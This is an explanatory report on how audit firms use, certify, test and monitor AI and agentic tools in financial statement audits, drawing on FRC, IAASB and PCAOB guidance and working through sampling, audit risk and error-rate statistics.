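# AI in financial auditing: deployment controls, oversight and the limits of verification

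## What an audit promises and what AI now does in one

A company's management prepares its financial statements: the balance sheet, the income statement, the cash flow statement and the notes that explain them. In a financial statement audit, an independent accounting firm examines these statements and gives a written opinion on whether they follow the applicable accounting rules. Audit firms have long used software for parts of this work. They now also use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, to read contracts, match documents and search their own manuals, and some have begun to use AI agents that carry out several steps with little instruction.

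The people who rely on an audit opinion are mostly outsiders, such as shareholders and lenders, who cannot inspect the company's books themselves. But the company pays the auditor who judges its work, and this awkward arrangement is a large part of why auditors must follow strict rules on independence.

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, says in *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 200* (2022) that the purpose of an audit is to raise intended users' confidence in the financial statements. An audit promises less than many readers of accounts assume. A clean opinion gives shareholders no assurance that the company will survive or that its directors run it well.

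### Reasonable assurance

A clean opinion concerns only material misstatements, so some figures may still be wrong. A misstatement is material if the error or omission, whether accidental or fraudulent, could influence the decisions of people who use the statements. An error of £40,000 would be negligible in a supermarket chain's accounts but could be material in a village shop's. The nature of an item matters as well as its size, so a small payment can be material if it went secretly to a director.

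Even for material misstatements, the auditor offers reasonable assurance, which is a high but not absolute level of confidence. Some of the doubt comes from the accounts themselves. Management has to estimate, for instance, how many customers will never pay their bills. Several answers may be acceptable, and extra checking can't make the estimate certain. Doubt also remains because managers may withhold information or collude to forge documents, and the FRC points out that an auditor has no power of search and no training in authenticating documents.

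Users also want the opinion within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost, so the auditor cannot pursue every matter to the end. But the FRC does not accept difficulty, time or cost alone as a reason to skip a procedure that has no alternative or to settle for unpersuasive evidence. A firm therefore cannot defend weak evidence from an AI tool by arguing that checking it would have cost too much.

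Audit evidence is the information on which the auditor bases the opinion. Auditors judge its quantity, which the standards call sufficiency, and its quality, which the standards call appropriateness and define as relevance and reliability. They need more evidence when risk is higher and less when the evidence is better, but more evidence may not make up for poor quality. Information that contradicts management counts as much as information that supports it. The absence of information can also be evidence, for example when managers refuse to put a statement in writing.

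Each audit has an engagement team that gathers this evidence, and an engagement partner who leads the team and signs for its work. Everyone on the team must maintain professional scepticism, a questioning attitude toward evidence and explanations. Auditors may accept a document as genuine until something gives them reason to doubt it, but they may not accept thin evidence just because the managers have always seemed honest.

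### Samples and what they miss

Auditors seldom examine every transaction. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of public companies in the United States, defines audit sampling in its standard *AS 2315* as applying a procedure to fewer than all the items in an account to evaluate the whole.

In a worked example from the PCAOB, an auditor tests every twentieth item in an account of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000 in those 50 items. Because the sample is a twentieth of the account, the auditor multiplies the error by twenty and projects an overstatement of $60,000. The auditor then compares this figure with the tolerable misstatement, the largest error that the account could contain without making the financial statements as a whole materially wrong. If that limit is $50,000, the projection is too high and the auditor has to resolve the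 problem. A projection of $10,000 would leave room for the possibility that the sample understates the account's actual error.

Sampling risk is the chance that an auditor's sample does not represent the whole, and a larger sample reduces it. Testing every item removes it, which is much of the appeal of software that can process a whole ledger. But the PCAOB also warns of nonsampling risk, which remains however many items the auditor tests. For example, an auditor can ask every customer in the ledger to confirm its debt and still learn nothing about debts that nobody recorded, or examine a faulty document without noticing the fault. A tool that processes every contract a company has signed can fail in both ways.

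### The audit risk model

Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives a clean opinion on statements that contain a material misstatement. Auditors often break it into parts with a simple formula:

Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is how prone an item is to material misstatement before anyone considers the company's controls. This risk is usually low for a bank balance and high for a valuation of pending lawsuits. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent a misstatement or catch it in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures also miss it. As the PCAOB's *AS 1101* explains, inherent and control risk belong to the company, and the auditor can only assess them. The auditor controls detection risk by choosing what to test, when and how thoroughly.

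Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%. The item is as error-prone as it could be, so inherent risk is 100%. The company's controls would stop about half of all material misstatements, so control risk is 50%. The permitted detection risk is then 5% ÷ (100% × 50%), or 10%, which means the auditor must plan procedures that would miss a material misstatement no more than one time in ten. If the controls stopped nothing, the permitted detection risk would fall to 5% and the auditor would need more evidence. If the controls let through only a tenth of material misstatements, it would rise to 50%.

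In its sampling standard, the PCAOB splits detection risk again, into the risk that broad comparisons (such as this year's wage bill against the number of staff) miss a misstatement and the risk that detailed tests miss it. If the comparisons in the example would miss a misstatement 30% of the time, the detailed tests can be allowed to miss it 33% of the time, because 30% of 33% is roughly the permitted 10%. A firm that adds a new analytical tool can therefore justify a smaller sample, provided it has judged the tool's miss rate correctly.

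That proviso matters because the inputs are judgements. The PCAOB presents the model as something some auditors find useful for planning, not as a complete formula, and the FRC likewise treats risk assessment as judgement rather than precise measurement. The arithmetic still shows how a wrong input affects audit risk. If an auditor relied on a faulty AI summary of the company's controls and set control risk at 50%, when those controls actually caught nothing, procedures with a detection risk of 10% would leave an audit risk of 10%, double the target. An AI tool can therefore weaken an audit without examining any transactions. Testing might expose the mistake if it turned up more errors than the assessment implied, and the PCAOB expects auditors to revise the assessment when that happens.

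### Who sets and enforces the rules

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which many countries adopt or adapt. Its ISQM 1 requires each firm to run a system of quality management for all its audits, while ISA 220 covers quality on each individual audit. National regulators enforce the standards because the IAASB has no power to punish anyone. In the United Kingdom, the FRC issues its own versions of the standards, monitors audit quality and takes action against firms and accountants. In the United States, the PCAOB sets and oversees separate standards for audits of public companies and of registered brokers and dealers. In September 2026 it adopted amendments to its quality control standard, QC 1000. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes the international ethics code, including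 the rules on independence. None of these bodies wrote its core standards with language models in mind, although the IAASB has draft revisions of its evidence standards open for comment until 15 December 2026.

### Language models, AI tools and agentic tools

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to generate new text in response to an instruction, called a prompt. On an audit, it is usually part of an AI tool, a system that contains one or more language models and often other components, such as a program that turns scanned pages into text, a search engine, a calculator or a set of fixed rules. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), written for the technical teams at audit firms, describes several jobs the model can do in such a system, including retrieving information, reasoning about it, summarising it and criticising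 another component's output.

An agentic tool is an AI tool that pursues a goal over several steps, with some freedom to choose them. A language model usually acts as the orchestrator, which interprets the goal, draws up a work programme, passes tasks to other components, combines their results and proposes what to repeat. Designers can give the orchestrator all of these functions or only a few. More freedom makes the tool more flexible but, in the FRC's view, may also make it riskier, because one bad decision by the orchestrator can affect everything that follows.

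A person using an ordinary AI tool prompts each action and reviews the result as appropriate. With an agentic tool, the person may instead set the goal at the start and then step in only at control points, which are defined moments when the tool must stop for a human decision or check.

### What AI does on an audit in 2026

In the second half of 2025 the IAASB held eight roundtables with 243 participants from six continents, including auditors, regulators, investors and academics. *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026), its summary, lists four uses that firms were expanding: detecting anomalies, testing transactions in detail, tying the figures in financial statements to their sources, and finding the right passage in the firm's methodology. The summary reports what participants described, without counting audits or giving error rates, so it is good evidence of the kinds of tools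 firms have but weak evidence of how common or accurate those tools are.

Anomaly detection is based on the oldest idea of the four and doesn't require a language model. It is usually applied to journal entries, the individual records in a company's ledger. Managers can inflate profits by posting false entries, so auditors have long used simple rules to pick out entries with odd values or posting times. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) describes an imaginary firm using the newer method to audit a listed retailer. The team first checks that the ledger is complete and that each entry shows its date, time, poster, description, value and accounts. A machine-learning model then scores every entry by how unusual it is compared with the rest. The team also uses fixed rules, because the model can find only what is rare. If the company always posts an item to a strange account, the model will score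 it as normal. The tool combines the scores, and the auditors investigate every entry above a threshold, starting with the features that made it stand out.

In the FRC's example, some entries scored high because their values were uncommon for journals with that description, posted at that time. The team found that the values were correct, so perhaps the entries around them, which had not scored high, were the unusual ones. The team examined those too and found wrong descriptions on genuine transactions. The tool had flagged entries related to the errors but not the errors themselves, and the team found them only because its methodology required it to ask why each score made sense.

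AI transaction testing follows the same logic as the manual test. To check whether each sale in the auditor's sample happened, the tool takes the invoice, delivery note and bank record, converts scanned pages to text, extracts the customer, date and amount, and compares them with the ledger. Matches go into the working papers with links to the documents, and the auditor looks into the mismatches. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* lists matching documents to samples among current and potential uses, along with summarizing minutes and translation. A language model can find the amount on an invoice even in a format the tool's designers never saw, but it doesn't protect against a well-made forgery, because the forged details would match the ledger.

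Tying out the statements is a more clerical task, which involves checking that every figure in the accounts agrees with the ledger and with the same figure wherever it appears again. The tool extracts each number with its label, recalculates the totals, compares repeated figures and lists the differences. In a careful design, the language model sends the arithmetic to a calculator, as a request or a short piece of code, and continues with the result. The FRC regards this as much safer than letting the model do the arithmetic itself.

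Auditors search the firm's methodology through a chatbot. When an auditor asks, for example, what work the firm requires on a client's leases, a search component finds passages in the firm's manuals that seem relevant and places them in the model's context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. The model then composes an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It gives the model access to material missing from its training data, but an out-of-date or badly catalogued manual will lead to poor answers even when the model works well. The chatbot produces no evidence about the client, but a poor answer can still harm the audit by leading the team to do the wrong test.

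One of the FRC's illustrations combines such parts into something close to an agent. Auditors often check revenue by testing a sample of contracts, and an imaginary firm builds a tool to find the contracts where the company is most likely to have recorded revenue wrongly. The tool splits each contract into indexed passages. Using a prompt that specialists wrote in advance, the model extracts the passages that may signal risk. Some signals are plain, such as a refund clause or a contract longer than a set limit, and the tool records them. Others need interpretation, such as whether control of the goods passes to the customer gradually, and the model evaluates these passages with a separate prompt for each question. A calculator turns the results into a risk score, and human auditors test the contracts that score above a threshold. The model is instructed to refer any point it is unsure about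 to an auditor. The FRC sees some agentic behaviour in this, though people designed the whole workflow and the tool cannot depart from it.

### The expected move to agents

Participants in the IAASB's roundtables expected AI to have much more freedom than that. They foresaw agentic tools that first work alongside auditors and eventually run an audit from end to end, with people providing oversight and judgement. They insisted on human oversight however autonomous the systems become. EY announced a global roll-out of agentic AI in April 2026 and expects the technology to support all end-to-end audit activities by 2028, as The Paypers reported in *EY launches agentic AI in audit across global and MENA markets*.

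Participants in the IAASB's roundtables broadly supported its quality management standards as a foundation, but they lacked practical help with tools that are opaque, change over time or give different answers to the same question. In December 2025 the board chose to write non-binding guidance, reasoning that it could publish guidance faster than new standards and revise it as the technology changed. The first of four guides came out in November 2026, according to *International News* from ISCA, the Singapore accountants' institute. Before then, some firms already sorted their tools into tiers for approval, tested them repeatedly and monitored them after release for odd behaviour, but the roundtables showed that these practices varied widely between firms.

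## Certification: testing a tool before auditors may use it

Certification is an audit firm's internal process for approving a tool for a stated use. The firm designs and runs the process and decides what counts as a pass. Firms need a process like this because ISQM (UK) 1, the British version of the IAASB's quality management standard, requires them to have a system that gives reasonable assurance that their audits follow professional standards.

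The FRC's March 2026 guidance describes how certification could work for generative AI. According to the trade magazine The Accountant, the FRC considers it the first guidance of its kind from any audit regulator and did not write it in response to failings found by its inspectors. Its advice about what could go wrong is therefore based on reasoning rather than on known cases of AI damaging audits.

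### What can go wrong

The FRC divides the risks to audit quality into deficient output, misuse of sound output and non-compliant methodology. The third is the risk that the firm's own audit manual permits an approach that falls short of auditing standards, even if the tool works and the auditors follow their instructions.

Deficient output comes in five kinds. A tool that summarises a client's property leases, for example, might invent a break clause (hallucination), leave out a rent guarantee (omission), or present an option to extend the lease as a commitment to extend it (distortion). It might also get the dates right but conclude that a ten-year lease is short-term (faulty reasoning), or give the term as eight years in one paragraph and ten in another (inconsistency). Omissions are hard to test for because a tester can check an invented clause against the lease, but must already know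 what a complete summary would contain to notice that something is missing.

Auditors can also cause deficient output by giving the tool poor instructions or outdated documents. In one of the FRC's examples, a tool evaluates a client's controls one at a time and then combines the results. Because nobody has instructed it to look for weaknesses that several controls share, it may overrate the control system as a whole.

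Joining components creates further risks. The FRC calls it amplification when a small error grows as later steps process it. If a tool wrongly labels one supplier as a subsidiary, for instance, a later step might exclude every invoice from that supplier. Information can also become distorted even when each component performs as it should, much as a summary of a summary loses the qualifications in the original. Interface risk arises when components do not communicate as intended, for example when one writes dates with the day first and the next reads the first number as the month.

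In an agentic tool, many of these problems can start with the orchestrator, the language model that plans and directs the work. The FRC describes how it might drop part of the goal, draw up an unsuitable work programme, or attribute to another component a conclusion it never produced. On long tasks, the tool may have to compress its record of the task repeatedly to fit the context window, and each compression can slightly change the meaning of the original instruction. The final output may then answer a different question from the one the auditor asked.

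Auditors can misuse a tool even when its output is sound. An auditor might ask a tool to find and summarise any leases in a set of contracts, then mistake the result for a summary of the contracts as a whole. The auditor would then fail to look for other obligations that the client should have recorded as liabilities. Or an auditor might treat a tool's risk rating as a conclusion when the firm meant it only to inform the auditor's own judgement.

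The main methodology risk is overrating a new kind of evidence. A tool might process all 8,000 of a client's sales contracts where a team would have tested 60, but provide weaker evidence about each contract than a person's detailed test would. The FRC accepts that the two kinds of evidence may be impossible to compare numerically. It allows the AI procedure to be less persuasive than the one it replaces, provided the methodology does not overstate the procedure's value and the audit as a whole still meets the standards.

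Testing a tool's output addresses only the first of these risks. A tool could pass every test and still mislead auditors who misunderstand its scope. So the FRC also recommends training, suggests that certification may include checking the methodology against auditing standards, and wants methodology writers to work with the tool's developers.

### The regulator's account of language models

The FRC attributes language models' errors to finite computing power and four other limitations. In its view, models reproduce statistical patterns in language without truly understanding meaning, context or logic. What they learn depends entirely on their training data, which may be biased or out of date. They can learn only a finite number of patterns, and they spread their attention unevenly over a long input. Their context windows are finite, so they may lose important details.

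Parts of this account are out of date. No audit test would settle whether a model truly understands a lease, which is partly a philosophical question. The claim about logic is harder to defend in late 2026, when leading models write long mathematical proofs that proof-checking software accepts. The other limitations remain, but designers can partly work around them. Retrieval gives a model facts missing from its training data, and the FRC itself suggests splitting a large task into smaller prompts so that the tool can apply more computing power to it overall.

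Certification depends little on who is right about this. A model that can prove theorems may still overlook a clause in a badly scanned lease, and the firm needs to know how often that happens.

### What the firm certifies and what it can inspect

The FRC treats certification as covering a tool in a particular use case, so a firm might approve a chatbot for translating board minutes but not for classifying leases. The firm decides how broadly to define a use case. A broad definition such as "reviewing contracts" means fewer certifications, but each takes more work because the tool will handle more varied material.

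Certification usually begins with the tool's inputs. The firm can check that the manuals and databases the tool will search are complete, accurate, relevant and well catalogued. It can also check prompts that specialists wrote in advance. If auditors may write their own prompts during an audit, the firm cannot check these beforehand, so central testing gives less confidence and the FRC suggests that a more extensive review of the output may be appropriate.

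The certification team next examines the tool's architecture, meaning how its components fit together. The team considers whether the designers have split difficult work into manageable steps, placed checks where errors would do the most harm, and set fixed rules for what the tool may do on its own. Some of these rules apply to the output. For example, a tool that extracts invoice dates could reject any date outside a plausible range or withhold any figure that lacks a reference to its source.

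The firm can read the code of components it built itself, but it usually cannot do the same with a vendor's language model or find out what data the vendor used to train it. Access to the model's parameters would help less than access to code, because nobody can yet read an accounting rule from billions of numbers. The firm may be able to obtain an outside assurance report on the model, but the report may contain little about performance on the firm's own task. The FRC does not think this rules out using a model, but it does think the firm may have to rely more on testing the outputs.

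Testing a language model is very different from testing older software. A reviewer can read a short program that adds up a column of invoices and see why it will work for any column in the right format, and a few tests then confirm that nothing is broken. The reviewer has no similar way to show that a language model will work for every lease. A correct answer on one lease gives some reason to expect a correct answer on a similar lease, but it is hard to know in advance which differences between leases will affect the model's answer.

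### Choosing the tests and the pass mark

The FRC suggests testing a tool on default (typical) cases, edge cases and a diverse range of others, since the weak spots of an opaque system are hard to predict. For the lease tool, a default case might be a standard office lease, and an edge case might be a lease amended four times in separate letters. The diverse cases could come from different industries, countries and decades. The FRC also wants tests aimed at known weaknesses, such as overconfidence. For example, a tester might supply a lease with a missing page and see whether the tool reports the gap or fills it with a guess.

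People have to judge many of the results, because two good summaries of a lease can use different words. The FRC recommends marking results against structured criteria, which makes different markers more consistent. It also suggests testing components separately to find the weak ones. The firm may then redesign those steps, test them more rigorously or add a human check after them.

There is no official pass mark. The number and severity of deficiencies a firm should tolerate depend on how auditors will use the output and how closely they will review it. In the FRC's example of a tool that summarises board minutes, the firm can tolerate more errors because its auditors must read the minutes anyway.

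The FRC also accepts that a fallible tool may be better than the alternative. Suppose, using invented figures, that the usual sample would miss a certain kind of misstatement 20% of the time. A tool that covers every contract would miss it 5% of the time if its output were perfect, but the tool's own errors raise this to 12%. Using the tool would still reduce audit risk. But this argument works only if the firm has good reason to believe the 12% figure, and that takes a lot of testing.

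### How much a clean test proves

The FRC gives no minimum number of tests, but a firm can use basic statistics to work out what a given number establishes. For example, a firm might test a tool on 300 cases and find no failures. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and a higher error rate would make it even less likely. The firm can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

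The rule of three is a statistical shortcut for estimating the upper limit on a tool's error rate. After n tests without a failure, the limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n. The exact limit is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, this is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. Sixty tests without a failure therefore give a limit of about 5%, and a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 such tests. With 300 tests, a single failure raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

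A tool with a 1% error rate would get 200 invoices wrong out of 20,000. Whether that matters depends on which invoices they are, and the overall rate doesn't show that.

For an audit, the more useful figure is often the miss rate, the share of faulty items that the tool fails to flag. Most invoices are correct, so even a large test set may contain few faulty ones. If only six of the 300 test invoices were faulty and the tool caught all six, the firm could conclude only that the miss rate is below about 39%. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because the rule of three is too rough for such small numbers.) To show that the miss rate is below 10%, the detection risk the auditor could accept in the earlier audit risk model example, the tool would have to catch 29 out of 29 faulty invoices. Testers can plant errors to reach that number, though planted errors may be easier to catch than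 the work of a competent fraudster.

These limits also rest on assumptions that a certification team can easily break:

- The test cases should be a random draw from the tool's future work. A test set with plenty of edge cases, as the FRC recommends, is good for finding faults but is not a random draw. It is better to calculate a limit for each group. If 270 of the cases were routine leases and 30 were unusual, the limit for the unusual ones is about 10%, not 1%.
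- The developers should not have used the same cases to improve the tool. The FRC expects design and testing to inform each other, which is sensible, but if the team rewrites its prompts until all 300 cases pass, the clean result no longer says much about new cases. The team needs a fresh set for the final test.
- The markers should recognise every failure. If they notice only half, 300 apparent passes support a limit of 2%.

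### Errors over many steps

Agentic tools are harder to certify because one task involves many steps. If each step works 99% of the time, the chance that 20 steps in a row all work is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one run in five would contain at least one error.

| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
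| 98% | 90% | 67% | 36% |

The table shows the share of runs without any error, assuming that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. Neither assumption is quite right. If the same difficult documents cause several steps to fail together, the errors fall in fewer runs. In the extreme case, every step fails in the same 1% of runs and the other 99% have no errors. If a check after each step caught and fixed half of the errors, about 90% of the 20-step runs would finish with no uncorrected errors. Some errors, such as a misspelt street name, are also harmless.

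The arithmetic also supports testing the whole tool as well as its parts. For 99% of 20-step runs to be free of errors, each step would have to work about 99.95% of the time, and establishing that by the rule of three would take about 6,000 clean tests of each step. Three hundred clean runs of the complete tool would support the 99% figure directly. Component tests are still useful for finding where a failure began.

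### Updates and unfamiliar clients

Both calculations apply to one version of a tool working on one kind of material. When a vendor updates the tool's model, the new version may be better on average but worse at the firm's task, so strictly speaking the count of clean tests goes back to zero. If the firm then runs only 60 new tests and all of them pass, it can support a limit of 5%, compared with 1% before. In a 20-step tool, an update that lowered the reliability of each step from 99% to 98% would cut the share of clean runs from 82% to 67%. The one-point drop would be hard to notice by testing a single step.

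The FRC recommends version control, which means monitoring updates and controlling whether and how they reach the tool. If the vendor allows it, a firm could stay on the old version until it has tested the new one. Rerunning the old test cases takes little effort and can reveal new faults, but the firm also needs fresh cases if the developers have already tuned the tool on the old ones.

Test results may not apply to an unfamiliar client. If a firm tested its lease tool only on British shops and offices, it has no results for aircraft leases, so the rule of three gives no upper limit on the tool's error rate for them. Even within a familiar industry, errors may cluster by client, because each company has its own templates and vocabulary. Three hundred leases from three companies are therefore much weaker evidence about a new company than 300 leases from 300 companies. Unfamiliar documents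 could also make every step of a run less reliable. If each step's reliability fell to 95%, only about 36% of 20-step runs would be free of errors. That figure is rough because it assumes the steps fail independently, when here they would be failing for a common reason.

So a certificate should come with conditions. The FRC suggests giving auditors criteria for when to use a tool, based partly on where it performed badly during certification. It also lists reasons to restrict a tool more tightly, including narrow testing, results that vary with the prompt or use case, and deficiencies that reviewers may not reliably notice. In those cases, the firm could allow only prompts from an approved library, though this would make the tool less flexible.

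### Limited release, monitoring and recertification

Before full certification, a firm may release the tool to a few audit teams. The FRC notes that such teams often carry out the usual procedure in full alongside the AI procedure, so the audit does not depend on an unproven tool. Doing the work twice is expensive, but the firm learns how the tool performs on real client documents and whether auditors understand what it is for, which it would not learn from a laboratory test. Because the usual procedure can also be wrong, someone has to find out which result is wrong when the two differ, and both may have missed the same thing even when they agree.

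The FRC suggests that, after releasing a tool, firms monitor the quality and consistency of its outputs, patterns of failure, unexpected behaviour and the effect on audit quality. In principle, a firm could learn more from this monitoring than from certification. If 40 teams each check 100 outputs and record every correction, the firm has 4,000 results from real work. Those records would still omit errors the teams missed.

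Monitoring may lead to recertification, and the FRC lists several other reasons for it. A firm may recertify a tool when an update materially changes its performance, when teams want to use it for something materially different, or when the auditing standards or the firm's own policies change. It may also recertify a tool because enough time has passed, which is a useful backstop because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change.

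### What the FRC found at six firms

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the six largest UK audit firms certify tools: BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC. The regulator requested information from the firms in April 2024 and met them that summer. It read their policies and templates and followed the certification process for a small sample of tools. The review covers all kinds of automated tools that auditors use to assess risk or obtain evidence, many of which don't use AI. It describes the firms' processes but gives no error rates for the tools, so it is better evidence about how firms organise certification than about whether certification works.

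All six firms had a process for certifying tools before deployment, but some processes were less mature and lacked written policies. Each firm tested whether its tools worked as intended, for example by comparing actual and expected output or by reviewing the code. Most applied the same process to every centrally certified tool, whatever its risk. Some firms did not require central certification for tools that only a few teams used, but each team then had to assess the tool for its own audit. Some older tools had never been through the formal process because they were already in use when the firm introduced it.

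At most of the firms, the international network had designed the certification process. When the network had already certified a tool, some UK firms did no further testing, although they would typically have contributed to the network's work. Two firms gave each of these tools a UK owner and also put it through UK certification, relying partly on the network's tests. The FRC considered this approach effective because matters such as data confidentiality and audit methodology may differ in the UK.

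Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations and restrictions in the certification documents. The others said they communicated these through training and guidance where relevant. This seems a weakness, because a test result depends so much on the cases used. An auditor with an unusual client needs to know which cases the firm tested, and separate training material may not make that clear.

Some firms piloted their tools on lower-risk audits and avoided public interest entities, a category that includes listed companies, banks and insurers. This is a sensible way to limit harm during a trial, but it provides less evidence of how the tools perform on audits of complicated clients, where a failure would do the most damage.

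Most firms recertified a tool only when someone changed it, and they generally relied on the tool's owner to recognise that a change was significant. The FRC found better practice at two firms that required owners to confirm every year whether anything significant had changed, and at another that recertified every tool at least once every three years. Three years may be reasonable for a stable program that sorts journal entries, but it would be very long for a tool built on a vendor's language model. Keeping such a tool's certification up to date therefore depends almost entirely on noticing when the model is updated.

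The firms still made modest use of generative AI in 2024. The FRC found it in chatbots and other productivity aids, but not yet in tools that assessed risk or produced audit evidence. Firms acknowledged that AI created risks which their certification might not cover, and planned to add to the process. The FRC urged them to do so as soon as possible. It wanted them to consider, among other things, the version of the model and the reasons for choosing it, the training data, possible bias, and whether auditors could understand how the tool reached its output.

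The most serious gap was in monitoring. Firms generally tracked only their more widely used tools, mainly to count users for licensing. One firm compared usage with targets, but none formally monitored how its tools affected audit quality. That effect is hard to measure, and counting users doesn't measure it, because a tool that hides misstatements could be as popular as one that finds them. The FRC encouraged firms to develop policies or metrics for monitoring the effect on audit quality, partly to identify tools that were not having the desired effect.

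### What has changed since the review

There is little public evidence of what these six firms have changed. The clearest sign of change across the profession is the tiered approval that participants described at the IAASB's roundtables, which differs markedly from the uniform process the FRC found at most of the six. Participants also described procedures for escalating a tool's abnormal behaviour and lighter approaches for smaller practices. But the roundtables included people from many countries, and the published summary does not name the firms that had adopted these practices or report whether anyone had begun to measure audit quality.

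When the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) announced its 2026 report on technology in audits, it cautioned that its observations were not a comprehensive assessment of how effective firms' tools are. IFIAR (2026) based these observations on information that others had shared with it.

Deployment has meanwhile moved well beyond chatbots. *KPMG launches AI-enabled audit platform in the US* (Umesh, 2026) reported in November that KPMG's American firm had introduced an "AI-native" audit platform. The FRC reviewed KPMG's UK firm, so this is not a direct before-and-after comparison, and a product launch does not show how the firm certified the platform. Still, the launch suggests that the FRC's picture of generative AI in 2024 is out of date, and that firms now need the AI-specific certification they were only planning then.

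The IAASB is trying to make certification processes more consistent between firms through four guides, with advice from a group of industry experts and regulators. The *Technology Quality Management Guide Series* began on 11 November 2026 with an introduction and Guide 1, *Common Conceptual Foundation*. Guide 1 defines the AI tools that the series covers and describes the stages of their life cycle. It also sets out the quality management responsibilities of the firm and the engagement team, and considerations that help a firm identify and assess risks to quality.

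The guides are non-binding, so a firm with weak certification does not breach any requirement just by ignoring them, though it may still breach ISQM 1. The IAASB expects to publish Guide 2, the one closest to certification, in January or February 2027. It will cover what a firm should do before deployment. Guide 3, on use and oversight within an audit, should follow in April or May. Guide 4 will cover monitoring and remediation after deployment, the area where the FRC found the six firms weakest. The board plans to release it in July or August 2027 as part of an integrated edition.

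## Audit evidence: what an AI output can prove

Even a certified tool can give an auditor very little evidence. If a tool reads every invoice correctly, its output shows what the invoices state, but the auditor must still decide how far that supports a figure in the accounts. Under auditing standards, the auditor judges whether the evidence is sufficient (enough of it) and appropriate (relevant and reliable).

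According to the PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024), the relevance of audit evidence depends on the design and timing of the procedure. Its reliability depends on the nature and source of the information and on how the auditor obtained it.

Auditors test a figure by testing its assertions, the separate claims it implies. A sales figure, for instance, implies that the sales happened and that the company has left none out. A tool that matches 20,000 invoices to delivery notes provides evidence that the sales happened. It provides almost no evidence that the customers will pay, and matching another 20,000 invoices would not help, because the matches have little relevance to payment.

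The reliability of an AI output depends on both the client's document and how accurately the tool processes it. Certification covers only the processing, so a certified tool can summarize a false invoice accurately and still give the auditor false information.

### Three uses of an output

An auditor can use an AI output to decide where to look, to select items for testing, or as audit evidence, and each use calls for a different degree of confidence in it.

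In the FRC's hypothetical example, an AI tool summarises board minutes to guide the auditor's attention. The auditor also reads the minutes, so they may still notice a lawsuit that the summary omits. The firm in the example considered whether a more complex tool might make that reading unnecessary, but doubted that current models could be consistent enough.

The contract-scoring tool described earlier selects contracts for people to test, and the evidence comes from those tests, so selecting a safe contract by mistake only wastes time. If the tool misses a risky contract, that contract gets no such test, and by default nobody reviews the tool's classifications one by one. The firm therefore needs good evidence from certification that the tool finds risky contracts. In the FRC's example, the firm first decides how much assurance it needs from this procedure, given its other work on revenue.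 It then judges how well the tool must identify risky contracts and sets the score threshold to match. A lower threshold selects more contracts and misses fewer risky ones.

When a tool selects contracts because they look risky, auditors cannot project the errors in them onto the whole account, as they would with a random sample, because those contracts do not represent the rest. Suppose the selected contracts account for £60 million of a company's £90 million revenue, and the auditor finds no errors in them. If £2 million is material, an error of about 7% in the other £30 million would make the accounts materially wrong. The PCAOB requires auditors to determine whether there is a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement among the items they did not select and, if there is, to perform procedures that address it.

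An AI output serves as evidence when, for example, a tool matches a sale to its documents and the team relies on the match without looking at the documents. Any error by the tool then becomes part of the evidence for the audit opinion. The FRC expects the auditor to evaluate the quantity and quality of the evidence here, not just its reliability. A firm cannot do that by citing the tool's accuracy, because even a very accurate tool may provide evidence for the wrong assertion.

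An auditor can use the same output for more than one purpose. In an example from the PCAOB, an auditor analyses a company's purchasing records to see how much it pays to new suppliers, which may reveal a risk. The analysis also matches every payment to an approved order and an invoice, which tests whether the expenses were real. The auditor may use it for both purposes but must achieve both objectives. An anomaly score can be good enough to suggest where to look without showing that the low-scoring entries are correct, though a team short of time may be tempted to treat it as evidence that they are.

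### Does testing every transaction beat sampling?

Suppose a ledger has 1,000,000 entries, of which 500 are misstated. A tool flags 90% of the misstated entries and wrongly flags 1% of the correct ones. It catches 450 misstatements and misses 50, but it also flags 9,995 of the 999,500 correct entries. The auditor receives 10,445 flags, and only about one in 23 marks an actual misstatement.

The tool is still far better than random sampling at finding misstatements. An auditor would have to draw about 6,000 random entries to have a 95% chance of including at least one misstated entry. A sample that size would contain three on average. Investigating everything the tool flags could turn up 450 misstated entries.

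Investigating the flags at 15 minutes each, though, would take about 2,600 hours. The firm could make the tool stricter about what it flags. If that cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and the catch rate to 70%, there would be about 1,350 flags, and roughly one in four would be real misstatements. But the tool would miss 150 misstatements instead of 50.

Auditors can also save time by grouping flags with a common cause. The PCAOB's example is invoices that differ from the payments received only because exchange rates moved, where the contracts allow for this and the company has accounted for it properly. Unrelated flags may need separate investigation. The PCAOB does not say how many flags the auditor must examine or how, but the auditor must determine whether the flagged items, individually or together, indicate misstatements or weak controls. The auditor therefore cannot dismiss flags just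 because most are probably false.

The 50 missed misstatements are harder to deal with because only about one in 20,000 of the 989,555 unflagged entries is wrong. If the auditor tested 3,000 of these entries at random and found no errors, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.1% on the error rate, which still allows for about 990 missed misstatements. Lowering that limit to 50 misstatements would take about 59,000 tests, all without errors. A team can't realistically confirm the tool's miss rate this way on the client's own ledger, so it has to rely on the firm's earlier testing.

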